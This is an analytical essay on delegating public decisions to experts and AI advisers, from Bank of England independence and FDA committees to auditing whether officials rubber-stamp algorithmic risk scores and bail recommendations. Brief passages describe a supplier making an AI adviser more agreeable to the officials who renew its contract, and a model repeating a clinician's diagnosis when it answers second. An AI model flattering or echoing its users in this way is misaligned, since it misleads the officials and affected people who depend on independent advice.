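On 6 May 1997, days after Labour won the election, the new chancellor, Gordon Brown, raised the interest rate by a quarter point and announced that the Bank of England would set it from then on. The Independent quoted him as saying he did this because of a growing perception that "short-term political considerations" had dominated decisions.

Expected inflation fell at once. Spiegel, in *Central Bank Independence and Inflation Expectations*, estimated it by comparing yields on ordinary government bonds with yields on bonds that compensate investors for inflation. For the longest bonds, expected average inflation fell by 0.34 percentage points in a day and by 0.60 within two weeks. This was a large drop, given that Labour had already promised to keep the existing target. The Bank's new power may not explain all of it, since Brown raised the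 rate in the same announcement and other news could have affected bond prices over the two weeks.

Brown gave the Bank control of the interest rate but kept control of the goal.

| | Before May 1997 | After May 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| **Who sets the inflation target** | The chancellor | The chancellor |
| **Who sets the interest rate** | The chancellor, after hearing the governor | A committee of nine at the Bank |
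| **What the public can read** | The Bank's forecast, and minutes after about six weeks | The Bank's forecast, the committee's minutes and each member's vote |
| **What follows a large miss** | Criticism, and eventually an election | An open letter from the Bank to the chancellor |
| **How ministers can get a different rate** | Reject the advice | Overrule the Bank publicly, or change the target |

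The committee began with the governor, two deputies, two other Bank executives and four outside economists appointed by the government, all on renewable three-year terms. Members of Parliament question them at hearings. If inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the target, the Bank must write to the chancellor explaining why, what it will do, and when it expects inflation to return to the target. The target is now 2%, on a different measure of prices. In 1997 ministers also kept a right to overrule the Bank in the national interest, but did not specify when they would use it.

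In its letters, the Bank must explain misses that a long-run average would hide. In 2022, when inflation was heading for double figures, Economics Observatory noted that it had averaged 2% over the first 25 years of independence. Almost a third of readings over the same period fell outside the range of 1% to 3%, according to AJ Bell's *The Bank of England's scorecard after 25 years of independence*. Neither number isolates the effect of independence, because inflation had already come down to about 3% under Clarke.

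No one automatically loses their job for missing a target. Fixed terms protect committee members from a chancellor who dislikes a particular vote, though ministers can still influence the committee through appointments. Hix, Vivyan and Høyland studied eleven years of the committee's decisions and found evidence that chancellors had shifted the balance of votes by choosing its members.

The handover also clarified who was responsible. Before 1997 the Bank published the forecasts and the chancellor set the rate, so each could blame the other if inflation missed the target. Afterwards the chancellor was responsible for setting the target and the Bank for meeting it. Openly delegating the decision made responsibility clearer than even very public advice had.

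### American drug approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell a new drug, and it can first ask a committee of outside experts to review the application. The committee discusses the evidence in public and usually votes, for example on whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees* explains that these votes are only advice and that the agency's leaders make the decision.

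The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) nearly always follows its advisory committees' positive votes and often, but less reliably, follows their negative ones. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (2023), a study led by Joseph Daval, covered 409 meetings on prescription drugs between 2010 and 2021 and found that 88% of the agency's actions matched the votes. In AJMC's *ISPOR panelists ask can the FDA advisory committee process be strengthened*, Daval says that for votes on approval, 86% matched the agency's action a year later. The agency refused 67% of the drugs that received negative votes, so it must have agreed with more than 86% of the positive votes.

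An earlier study, *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019), seems to point the other way. It examined 376 voting meetings from 2008 to 2015 and found that when the FDA disagreed with its committees, the agency was usually stricter. Timing may explain part of the difference. According to RAPS's *When FDA and advisory committees disagree*, the agency was stricter than its committee in 62 decisions. Of these, 48 concerned new products, 29 of which the agency later approved. A study that allows more time after the vote will count some of those refusals as agreement.

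Approvals against a negative vote have since become rare. Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions* reports that the consultancy 3D Communications found six between 2017 and 2022, counting both drugs and devices. One was the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm, whose approval in 2021 caused widespread outrage, partly because the FDA's own advisers had opposed it. Because the vote was published, doctors, journalists and legislators could see the disagreement and demand an explanation without first evaluating the clinical trials themselves, which few people can do.

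The FDA can agree with its committees often without being controlled by them. Both read the same trial results, and the agency might have reached most of the same decisions without a vote. The FDA also decides when to consult a committee. The Federation of American Scientists reports that 55% of approved drugs had gone to a committee in 2010 but 6% in 2021. Arnold Ventures counts 50 meetings on drugs in 2012 and 18 in each of 2020 and 2021. The decline may have good reasons, such as more applications with clear results, but an agency that finds public disagreement awkward can avoid it by convening fewer committees.

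The FDA can also hold a committee meeting without a vote. In 2023 its commissioner, Robert Califf, said that committees did not exist to produce "gladiator votes". Public Citizen, a consumer group, quoted the remark while arguing for at least as many votes as before. Califf had a point, since a yes or no leaves out the doubts that members expressed. But an agency can find a sentence in a day of discussion to support almost any decision, which is much harder to do with a vote of eight to five.

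### "Following the science"

The British government held 30 press conferences on the pandemic between 17 March and 17 April 2020, and speakers at 15 of them used some version of the phrase "following the science". The count comes from *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's report on political decision-making. Most of the science came through the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which brought together experts from government, universities and industry. SAGE gave a consensus view on scientific questions but had no power to make policy.

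The advisers told the inquiry that ministers had made the decisions. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, said that "science advisers advise and ministers decide", and that the slogan had blurred the two roles. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, called the slogan a misunderstanding that could mislead, because ministers also had to weigh economic, social and practical matters.

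Ministers mostly agreed about who had decided, though not about the slogan "following the science". Boris Johnson, then prime minister, said he had realised as early as February 2020 that only elected politicians could settle such moral and political dilemmas, but his government kept using the phrase. Northern Ireland's health minister, Robin Swann, saw nothing wrong with it, since politicians had considered the advice and then decided. Arlene Foster, Northern Ireland's first minister, described following the science as "something of a comfort blanket for society in general".

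Hallett concluded that the phrase obscured ministers' accountability by implying that scientists had dictated the decisions. She thought it might also have contributed to the abuse some scientists received. Vallance had a similar impression that politicians "wanted to sort of slightly hide behind this at times".

The public couldn't check the claim when ministers were making it most often. The government released a first set of SAGE papers on 20 March 2020 but no minutes until 29 May. As with the Emirati Cabinet's AI advisers, people knew the advice existed but not what it was. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* notes that ministers lifted most restrictions in England on 4 July despite advice that this was high-risk. Economic concerns strongly influenced that decision, but the government never published its economic advice, so readers of SAGE's papers could see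 only part of what ministers had considered.

It is also unclear how well ministers understood the science they were said to be following. Vallance wrote in his private notes that Johnson struggled with doubling times and with the difference between relative and absolute risk. Ministers often mistook scenarios, which explore what would happen under certain assumptions, for forecasts. In Northern Ireland, they received the science through two senior advisers. Michelle O'Neill, the deputy first minister, told the inquiry she still didn't know whether those briefings reflected the advisers' own reading of SAGE or the views of colleagues elsewhere in the UK. Hallett found no evidence that Northern Ireland's politicians had asked for the underlying papers.

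Her remedy is to publish technical advice and the minutes of expert groups as early as possible in an emergency, with exceptions for matters such as national security and personal safety. She wants economic and social advice published as well.

### Which safeguards would carry over to an AI adviser

The British and American cases suggest four conditions for using experts while keeping it clear who decided: the recommendation is public, an official who departs from it gives reasons, the expert has a limited task, and ministers can eventually replace the expert. AI makes some of these conditions easier to meet and others much harder.

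An office could publish an AI's advice within seconds. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, worried that naming the members of SAGE, the UK government's scientific advisory group for emergencies, exposed them and their families to threats, which is less of a concern with software. But a human adviser can object to a false account of what they said. In 1996 a member of the House of Lords complained that the six-week delay in publishing minutes of the Chancellor's meetings with the Governor of the Bank of England left room for "doctored minutes" (Hansard, 1996). The minister rejected this, and the Governor, Eddie George, could have contradicted any serious distortion in public. He gave his own account of their 1995 dispute in the Bank of England's *Monetary policy realities*.

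An AI adviser can't be relied on to do that. An official could also ask it the same question ten times, in slightly different words, and publish only the most convenient answer. The office would therefore need to log every request and response automatically, and someone other than the official should keep the log. It would also need a rule about which cases go to the AI. Otherwise, officials could skip the advice when they expect to dislike it, as the FDA is free to do.

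The duty to give reasons for departing from advice falls on the official, so it works in much the same way whoever gives the advice. Clarke's example suggests asking officials to state whether they dispute the adviser's facts or have a different aim. A housing officer who keeps a tenant in their home against an AI's advice might write that the AI missed a payment, or that it was right about the arrears but the family has a newborn. The first reason calls for correcting the system, and the second may call for changing the policy.

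The drawback is that only officials who reject the advice have to explain their decision. Publishing the advice makes it harder to ignore, which is useful when a minister has political reasons to ignore it, but the same pressure could lead a busy caseworker to accept recommendations without checking them. An office could reduce this risk by also requiring officials to give reasons for a random sample of the recommendations they accept.

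The Bank has a narrow task, with one main target and one main instrument, and it can usually see the results within about two years. SAGE had no such clear target, and the inquiry found that the government's failure to state its objectives had limited the value of SAGE's advice. AI systems could have tasks as narrow as the Bank's, such as estimating whether a tenant will clear their arrears within six months. But a general-purpose model will just as readily answer a question about what housing policy ought to be, so someone has to keep it to its task.

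**Ministers can replace the expert, but not too easily.** This condition carries over least well to AI. Unlike a governor, an AI has no career at stake, so it would have no career reason to soften its advice after an embarrassing mistake. But the company that owns it wants to keep the contract and can make the model more agreeable to the officials who decide on renewal. The company also has a reputation to protect, but one bad recommendation among millions will hardly damage it.

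A government could also replace an AI far too easily. Removing a central bank governor mid-term would cause a scandal, but a department could switch models or rewrite the AI's instructions the day after an unwelcome recommendation, and few outsiders would notice. If chancellors could shift the Bank's votes through appointments that everyone could see, ministers who controlled an AI's settings would presumably have even more influence. An AI adviser needs something like a term of office, in which the department uses a fixed version for a set period and publishes its reasons for any change before then, and the same rule should bind the supplier.

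A committee is also hard to reproduce with AI. When nine economists with different views split five to four, the public can see that the decision was close. A vote among nine copies of one model couldn't show that reliably. Disagreement among models from several companies might be more useful, although those models may have been trained on much of the same material.

The Bank is still the best precedent for open AI authority. An elected government kept control of the goal, publicly handed over one decision, and could take it back only in public. But when the Bank gets inflation wrong, its governor has to explain why to a parliamentary committee. The supplier or the head of the department could appear in an AI's place, but might explain how the system works and still be unable to account for a particular decision.

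Before Brown delegated, the Bank had also been publishing forecasts for four years, and *Part VI. United Kingdom* lists its performance against a clear public baseline among the reasons for his decision. A government considering open AI authority could gather similar evidence by publishing an AI's recommendations for several years while officials continue to decide. This evidence would be imperfect, because each decision changes what happens next. Clarke's refusals altered the economy the Bank was forecasting, and once the housing office has evicted a tenant, nobody can find out whether that tenant would have paid.

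## How to tell whether an official decides or only signs

Rubber-stamping means approving recommendations without a judgment that could have led to a different result. An auditor can't detect it from the signature on a single file and has to compare many cases, starting with the staffing figures and logs that most offices already keep. To get better evidence, the auditor has to withhold advice from officials or plant mistakes for them to find.

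### Time per case

Suppose the housing office receives 2,000 recommendations a day and has eight reviewers, each working seven hours. They have about 100 seconds per case, before breaks and phone calls. Nobody can read a tenancy file, a payment history and a doctor's letter in that time. An auditor can do this calculation before the system starts, using only the expected caseload and staffing figures.

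In 2023 ProPublica reported a far more extreme case at the American health insurer Cigna. Over two months in 2022, its doctors rejected more than 300,000 payment claims at an average of 1.2 seconds each, which is too little time to review a claim. Software checked whether each diagnosis matched the tests and procedures Cigna would pay for, and doctors signed the rejections in batches. Cigna said the process sped up payment for routine procedures and denied nobody care, because it took place after treatment. Policyholders sued in July 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of the case to proceed.

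A very short average review time can show that proper review was impossible, but less extreme averages are harder to interpret. An average of about 100 seconds could mean 100 seconds on every case, or ten seconds on each of ninety easy cases and fifteen minutes on each of ten hard ones. The uneven pattern is sensible if the official can recognize the hard cases. Even a long review time doesn't prove that the official reviewed the case properly, since they may have spent it reading the AI's own summary.

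### Override rates

The override rate is the share of cases in which the official departs from the AI's recommendation. A low rate can mean that the AI gives good recommendations or that nobody is checking them, and a high rate can mean that officials review carefully or that they depart arbitrarily. The rate does limit how many of the AI's errors officials can have corrected, because each correction requires an override.

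Spanish police have used a system called VioGén since 2007 to estimate whether a man who has abused his partner will do so again. An officer takes the woman's statement and fills in a form, and the software calculates a risk level, which determines her protection, from occasional checks to a guard on her home. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) cites officials as saying that police accept the software's risk level about 95% of the time. An external audit, Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, gives the same figure. But AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) attributes it to a 2014 study, so the later reports may be repeating one old measurement.

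Officers probably had no choice in some of that 95%. Martínez Garay (2025), in *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*, explains that officers may raise the risk level, and Martínez Cristóbal (2026), in *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano*, adds that they may not lower it. An officer who thinks the software has exaggerated the danger therefore has to accept its rating. Officers haven't always followed this rule. Del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a case in which the software rated a woman's risk as low and officers made the assessment worse by entering the level below without further inquiries. In September 2020 a Spanish court held the Interior Ministry liable for protecting her poorly.

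More overrides would not necessarily have protected more women. Martínez Garay discusses a study of 407 cases. The software rated 211 of the women at no appreciable risk, and three of them reported new violence within three months. Officers who raised 5% of those 211 ratings at random would probably have missed all three. However, The Star reports that in a judicial review of 98 homicides, VioGén had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk. Officers could have raised those ratings, but the count doesn't show whether they had seen any reason to.

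The ministry has changed the system considerably since 2014. In March 2019 it added a separate scale for the risk of homicide, and AlgorithmWatch reports that the number of high-risk ratings almost doubled. VioGén-2 followed in October 2024, and a new police protocol took effect in July 2025, according to *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy, 2025). The trade union CCOO notes that the protocol abolishes the "no appreciable risk" level, so "low" is now the minimum. The 95% figure predates VioGén-2, so it can't show how officers use the new system.

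Catalonia's prisons use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate, among other things, whether a prisoner will reoffend. Staff consult it before decisions on leave, transfers and parole. In AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, the Catalan official Jordi Camps says that its result matches that of the staff who validate it "in 95% of cases, if not more". This was an estimate in an interview, and staff could agree with the tool that often without simply deferring to it. Psychologists and social workers rate up to 43 factors that the software combines, so the result already contains a good deal of human judgment. The researcher Castillo Ocaranza found that RisCanvi was about as accurate as human experts and tended to be more lenient than prison officials.

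Even so, validators who change so few ratings can't correct many errors. *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit by Dribia for the Catalan authorities, examined released prisoners, about 7% of whom reoffended violently. The full version of RisCanvi had failed to rate 72% of these reoffenders as high risk, and had rated 10% of the other prisoners as high risk. That makes about 14 wrong ratings in every 100. Validators who changed five of those 100 ratings would leave at least nine wrong, even if every change was correct. Nobody could have foreseen all of the violent crimes, though, and the calculation is rough because the five and the 14 come from different groups of prisoners and the audit counts a "medium" rating as a failure to warn.

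Dribia recommended a new model, or at least new thresholds between risk levels. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports that the Catalan government planned to update the algorithm that year. It also reports that 79% of prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022 had no valid assessment at the time. An override rate doesn't show this problem because those prisoners had no current rating to override.

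Officials can also change a result without overriding it. From 2014, Polish job centres used 24 pieces of information to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. The clerk was supposed to have the final say. In HIIG's *Profiling von Arbeitslosen* (2018), the researcher Jędrzej Niklas says that many clerks left the decision to the computer, some used the profile as one part of a wider assessment, and others adjusted it to what the unemployed person wanted. A clerk who adjusted it by changing the answers on the form would get the desired profile without recording an override.

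*Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska) found that the Polish system shut many people out of employment programmes and left them no right of appeal. The country's human rights ombudsman challenged the system in the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled in 2018 that the government should have set out the use of personal data in a statute. Job centres stopped using the system in 2019.

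More direct evidence of this workaround comes from Virginia, where pretrial officers use a scoring tool to advise judges on whether to release defendants. Under state guidelines, officers should override no more than 15% of the tool's recommendations and must justify each override in writing. *Overriding (In)justice* (Riley, 2024) quotes an officer who, when a defendant was close to the threshold for release, would "go back and play with it" by changing answers about employment or drug use. Other officers put their doubts in a note to the court instead of recording an override. Two officers in one agency disagreed about whether a defendant needed 20 or 30 hours of work a week to count as employed. An auditor looking for this kind of influence needs every saved version of the form, including the ones officials replaced.

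### What officials decide without the advice

An office can measure how much the AI's advice changes decisions by withholding it from a random sample of cases. If officials agree with the AI 96% of the time without seeing its advice, then 97% agreement after seeing it is no sign of rubber-stamping. If agreement rises from 74% to 99%, the advice is changing about a quarter of decisions, possibly for the better.

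This comparison works only if the AI has also had no part in preparing the file. An official who reads an AI-written summary but never sees the recommendation hasn't decided independently of the AI. Officials may also take more care when they know they are being tested. After several years with a system, they may have learned to reason as it does, so it is best to collect the first sample before the system goes into use.

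Officials could instead record a provisional decision in each test case before seeing the recommendation, so that the auditor can see who changed their mind and in which direction. But people who have written down an answer may be more reluctant to abandon it, so the test may understate how much they defer in ordinary work.

### Adoption and resistance

Changing one's mind is good only if the new answer is better. The adoption rate, *r*, is the share of cases in which the official switched to the AI's answer, among those where the official was wrong at first and the AI was right. The resistance rate, *s*, is the share in which the official kept their own answer, among those where they were right and the AI was wrong. An official who accepts everything has an adoption rate of 100% and a resistance rate of zero, and one who ignores the AI has the reverse.

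Suppose the housing office has 1,000 yes-or-no cases. The AI alone gets 900 right, an official alone gets 800 right, and their errors are independent, meaning that an AI mistake makes a human mistake neither more nor less likely. Both are then right in 720 cases, only the AI in 180, only the official in 80, and neither in 20. If the official keeps every answer that the AI agrees with, the number of correct decisions they reach together is:

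720 + 180*r* + 80*s*

With both rates at 0.65, the total is 720 + 117 + 52 = 889, worse than the 900 the AI gets right alone. With *r* at 0.9 and *s* at 0.5, the total is 720 + 162 + 40 = 922. The table compares these results with those of other officials, and with a better AI that gets 980 cases right.

| Official's behaviour | Correct, with the 900 AI | Overrides | Correct, with the 980 AI | Overrides |
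|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything (*r* = 1, *s* = 0) | 900 | 0 | 980 | 0 |
| *r* = 0.65, *s* = 0.65 | 889 | 115 | 922 | 79 |
| *r* = 0.9, *s* = 0.5 | 922 | 58 | 968 | 28 |
| Ignores the AI (*r* = 0, *s* = 1) | 800 | 260 | 800 | 212 |
| Always picks the right side (*r* = 1, *s* = 1) | 980 | 80 | 996 | 16 |

With the 900 AI, the official who overrides 115 recommendations gets 33 more cases wrong than the one who overrides 58, even though he might look more independent. The more useful official overrides about 6% of recommendations, close to the figure for VioGén. A rate that low can therefore occur with good review or with no review.

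Adoption matters more than resistance in this example because the AI is right in 180 of the 260 disagreements. Review improves on the AI's 900 only if *s* is greater than 2.25 × (1 − *r*). An official who adopts 65% of the AI's corrections would need to resist about 79% of its mistakes to break even.

Calculating either rate requires knowing the right answer. Researchers who test doctors can use cases with an established diagnosis, but the housing office has nothing comparable for evictions. It could ask a panel of experienced officers to judge a sample of cases without seeing the AI's answer or the original official's, but any mistake the panel made would then count as the right answer. For VioGén, even waiting to see what happens isn't enough, since a woman may be safe only because the police protected her.

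### When the AI is right 98% of the time

When the same official works with the AI that is right in 980 of 1,000 cases, both are right in 784 cases, only the AI in 196, only the official in 16, and neither in 4. The official can correct at most 16 of the AI's mistakes but can wrongly overrule it in 196 cases. Even an official who corrects all 16 improves on the AI only if 784 + 196*r* + 16 is more than 980, which requires *r* to be above about 0.92. With *r* at 0.9 and *s* at 0.5, the official adds 22 correct decisions to the weaker AI's total but takes about 12 away from the better one's.

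The accuracy argument for having an official review every case therefore weakens as the AI improves, even if the official's work gets no worse. A fixed target for overrides would also become harmful. If an office expected officials to override this AI in 5% of 1,000 cases, at least 30 of the 50 overrides would be mistakes, because the AI is wrong in only 20 cases.

But the count treats all errors as equally serious. With the 980 AI, the official in the third row rescues eight cases and spoils about 20. That is still worthwhile if the rescued cases are, on average, at least two and a half times as serious as the spoiled ones. This might be true if the rescues prevent wrongful evictions and the spoiled cases let a few tenants run up more arrears. A rule that lets officials change decisions only in the tenant's favour could make this more likely. Under VioGén's similar rule, an officer can give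 a woman more protection than the software suggests but not less.

Average accuracy can also hide temporary failures. An AI that is right 98% of the time over a year may be wrong in half of its cases in the week after a faulty update, and an official who notices could save far more than 16 cases. None of this weakens the arguments for a human decider that don't rest on accuracy, such as respect for the affected person. An office that relies on those arguments should say so, because it may be accepting more wrong decisions in return.

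### Auditing shared errors

The calculations so far assume independent errors, but errors often coincide because some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose the 980 AI and the official are both wrong in 12 cases instead of four. Each is as accurate as before, but the official can now correct only eight of the AI's errors. Even with perfect resistance, *r* would have to exceed about 0.96 for review to improve on the AI.

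*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) gives several reasons to expect such overlap. A language model trained on text by doctors may pick up the same misleading habits of thought, and breast lesions that are difficult for radiologists tend to be difficult for AI too. Working independently doesn't guarantee different errors either. In a 1986 experiment, 27 separately written versions of a program failed together much more often than they would have by chance.

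One proposal is that hospitals, before adopting a model, use their own cases to measure how often the clinician and the model are both wrong. Clinicians record a diagnosis and plan without seeing the model's answer, and a fixed version of the model gets the same information. Evaluators then compare both answers with a reference standard set in advance and sort the cases into four groups: both right, only the clinician wrong, only the model wrong, and both wrong.

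Amoei and colleagues describe a hypothetical audit of 1,000 cases in which only the clinician is wrong in 8% of cases, only the model in 6%, and both in 1.5%. The clinician's total error rate is therefore 9.5% and the model's is 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 0.7% of cases (0.095 × 0.075). The overlap in the audit is 2.1 times that. They suggest rejecting a model if the overlap is more than, say, 1.2 times what independence predicts, with a stricter limit for cases in which an error could cause serious harm.

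Small audits can't settle the matter. At these error rates, a clinician and a model with perfectly independent errors would pass the test in only 3% of audits of 1,000 cases and 60% of audits of 20,000. A hospital with an unclear result would have to examine more cases or restrict the model to fewer uses. The audit is still a proposal, and Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published such a breakdown for a language model on its own cases.

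Errors that are independent in the audit may not stay independent in use. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which a model reproduced all of a clinician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it answered after the clinician, but in only 3% when it answered first. A model that sees the official's opinion may just repeat it, and the official may mistake the repetition for confirmation. Amoei and colleagues therefore want clinicians to record their judgment first and an independent second clinician to settle disagreements. They would also repeat the audit after every significant change to the model.

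### Planting errors

An auditor can test an official's vigilance more directly by slipping wrong recommendations into their ordinary work. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. A housing office would have to intercept each planted error before it affected a tenant. Officials should know that such tests happen but not when.

Suppose officials catch 39 of 60 planted errors, or 65%. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 60), or about 12 percentage points, so the true rate is plausibly between 53% and 77%. An auditor couldn't tell from this result whether these officials were better or worse than a team that caught 70%. Reducing the margin to five points would take about 350 planted errors.

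The catch rate understates the resistance rate, because officials would have got some of those cases wrong without any advice. If officials are right 80% of the time on their own, and the cases with planted errors are as hard as the rest, a 65% catch rate implies a resistance rate of about 81%. The test also needs to include correct recommendations, since an official who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

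The hardest part is making the errors realistic. Officials may easily spot a tenant whose recorded age is 190 and still miss a rent payment credited to the wrong account. The test should also continue after the first few weeks. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, found in experiments that people relied more over time on systems that gave them direct answers, and became worse at detecting even obvious mistakes.

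### Why some officials catch mistakes

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, ran something like this test by accident. Its child-welfare hotline used software to estimate the risk to a child from government records, and staff decided whether to investigate each call. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff saw with the ones the software should have shown. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. They did not catch every error, but they were clearly doing more than signing off on the software's recommendations.

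The supervisor's approval makes it hard to attribute rubber-stamping to the justification requirement alone. VioGén officers also have to write an additional justification, according to Martínez Cristóbal. How much this discourages them probably depends on how much time they have. If an official has 100 seconds per case and an override takes ten minutes to write up, each override uses the time for six other cases. According to a summary of an external audit in the AI Incident Database, VioGén officers raised scores less often when they felt overworked.

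It also helps if the official has information the software lacks. Allegheny's staff had heard the caller's account, which the software didn't use, and could look up the family's records. Polish clerks also interviewed people, but used a computer form that offered 22 fixed answers to a question about the main obstacle to finding work. Spanish police hear the woman's story in person, although AlgorithmWatch reports complaints that too few of them have training in gender violence to know which details matter. An official who has only the information the AI used, and less time to consider it, will rarely have a good reason to disagree.

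Fear of blame can push overrides in one direction. Martínez Cristóbal argues that a Spanish official who overrides the software takes personal responsibility for any disaster, while one who follows it can blame the protocol. In Virginia, by contrast, some officers recommended detaining people accused of rape or child abuse whom the software would have released, partly because they worried about the reaction if one of these people reoffended. An auditor should therefore count harsh and lenient overrides separately, since officials who make many harsh ones and no lenient ones may be protecting themselves.

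The contrast between Spain and Allegheny arises partly because researchers measured different things. The Spanish figures show how often police changed a score, while De-Arteaga and colleagues knew which scores were wrong. Spanish police might do just as well if measured the same way. The Interior Ministry could check this in its own files by finding women whose first form contained an answer that later proved false, recalculating the score, and seeing whether the officer had already raised the original one.

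## What judges do with algorithmic recommendations

Spanish police and Catalan prison staff reportedly agree with their risk tools about 95% of the time. American judges reject algorithmic advice about bail much more often, and researchers have studied these rejections enough that they can estimate whether they improve decisions.

### Bail and the outcomes nobody sees

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides what happens to the person until trial. The judge can release them on a promise to return, add conditions such as supervision, require money (cash bail), or keep them in jail. Judges often have only a few minutes to weigh the risk that the person will miss a court date or commit another crime.

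Many courts give the judge a risk score. Dozens of American jurisdictions use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a statistical tool based on a person's age and eight facts about their criminal history. It rates the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest from 1 to 6, and flags people who may commit a violent crime. Local policymakers in each jurisdiction set the rules that turn these ratings into a recommendation, including how much risk justifies bail.

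These tools predict only moderately well. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, reports that studies of six pretrial tools found accuracy between 0.64 and 0.73, measured as the chance that a tool gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen person who offends than to one who doesn't. Guessing would achieve 0.5 and perfect prediction 1.

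The selective labels problem makes it hard to check either the judge or the tool, because the judge's own decision determines which outcomes researchers can see. If a judge jails someone who would have come back to court, nobody finds out. Researchers could estimate how jailed people would have behaved by looking at released people with the same score, but the estimate may be wrong because the judge may have jailed some people for reasons the score leaves out, such as a threat against a witness.

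### Two trials with sitting judges

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) avoided part of this problem in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* by running a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Judges there decided whether to require cash bail, and they saw the PSA's recommendation in a randomly chosen half of cases.

Suppose judges decide 1,000 cases with the score and 1,000 without it. With the score, they release 700 people who behave and 150 who don't. Without it, they release 720 who behave and 140 who don't. Because chance determined which cases came with a score, each group should contain about the same unknown number of people, *N*, who would behave if released. Judges imposed unnecessary bail on *N* − 700 people with the score and *N* − 720 without it. The difference is 20 whatever *N* is, so the score led to 20 more cases of unnecessary bail. It also led to 10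 more releases that went wrong. The researchers can therefore measure how the score changed the number of mistakes without knowing the total.

The method assumes that the score affects people only through the judge's decision. It would fail if, for example, judges told defendants their scores and this changed the defendants' behavior.

In interim results from 1,891 first arrests, judges matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases when they did not see it and 75.5% when they did. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about four points, so judges would have made most of the matching decisions without it.

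The advice did not make judges measurably more accurate. Their overall error rate, the rate of unnecessary bail and the rate of releases that went wrong all hardly changed. The results were similar for men and women and for white and non-white defendants.

The PSA never decided a case alone in the trial, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for how well it would have done. Even at the favourable end of that range, it would have imposed more unnecessary bail than the judges did. Judges were clearly the better choice if unnecessary bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed court date, or 0.35 times as bad as a new violent crime. No weighting the researchers tried clearly favoured the PSA. They also tested Llama 3, a 2024 language model, which was harsher than the judges too, but current models are so much more capable that this result is mostly of historical interest.

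A second trial, in four Utah counties, found a similar shift among judges who disagreed with the PSA for the opposite reason. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial and gives the figures used to calculate the table's Utah percentages.

| | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| **First-arrest cases** | 1,891 | 9,855 |
| **Agreement when judges did not see the advice** | 69.9% | About 42% |
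| **Agreement when judges saw it** | 75.5% | About 48% |
| **Usual disagreement** | The PSA recommended bail and the judge released | The PSA recommended release and the judge imposed bail |

Showing judges the advice removed a little under a fifth of the disagreements in Dane County and about a tenth in Utah. Utah judges made this decision from written files, without a hearing, so seeing the defendant in person, which people sometimes suggest is why judges depart from a score, can't explain the results there.

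Imai and colleagues also question how useful risk scores are to judges. A score estimates what a person will do if released without bail, but the judge needs to know whether bail would change that. Bail might prevent one person from committing a crime, make no difference to another, and even lead a third to commit one, perhaps because they lost their job during a few weeks in jail. A judge who ignores a high score may have noticed that bail wouldn't help, but the Dane County analysis would still count the decision as a mistake if the person offended.

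### Judges who overrule the algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines whether some judges are good at rejecting algorithmic advice and others are bad at it, a difference that an average can hide. It covers 62 judges who decided 37,855 bail cases in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges rejected 12% of the local tool's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, or 18% overall. Because the tool recommended release in about 84% of cases, a judge who released every defendant would have agreed with it slightly more often than these judges did.

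A lenient judge will usually release more people who go on to offend than a strict one, even if both are equally good at spotting risk. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated what would have happened if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

Some of those low-scoring defendants had been in jail, so their outcomes were missing. To account for this, the researchers relied on how the court assigns cases. The judge on shift hears the case, so judges working comparable shifts see similar defendants. Some judges release nearly all low-scoring defendants and others release fewer. For each judge, the researchers plotted the share of this group released against the share of those released who missed court or faced a new arrest. They then extended the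 line through these points to a release rate of 100%, where no outcomes would be missing, to estimate how the whole group would have behaved if released.

By this measure, about 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Judges' choices raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by an average of 2.4 percentage points. Of the people they released, 15.9% missed court or were arrested again, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everyone had been released. This suggests that many judges were detaining the wrong people. An estimated 69% of judges would have done better by choosing at random, though the margin of error is nearly 28 percentage points.

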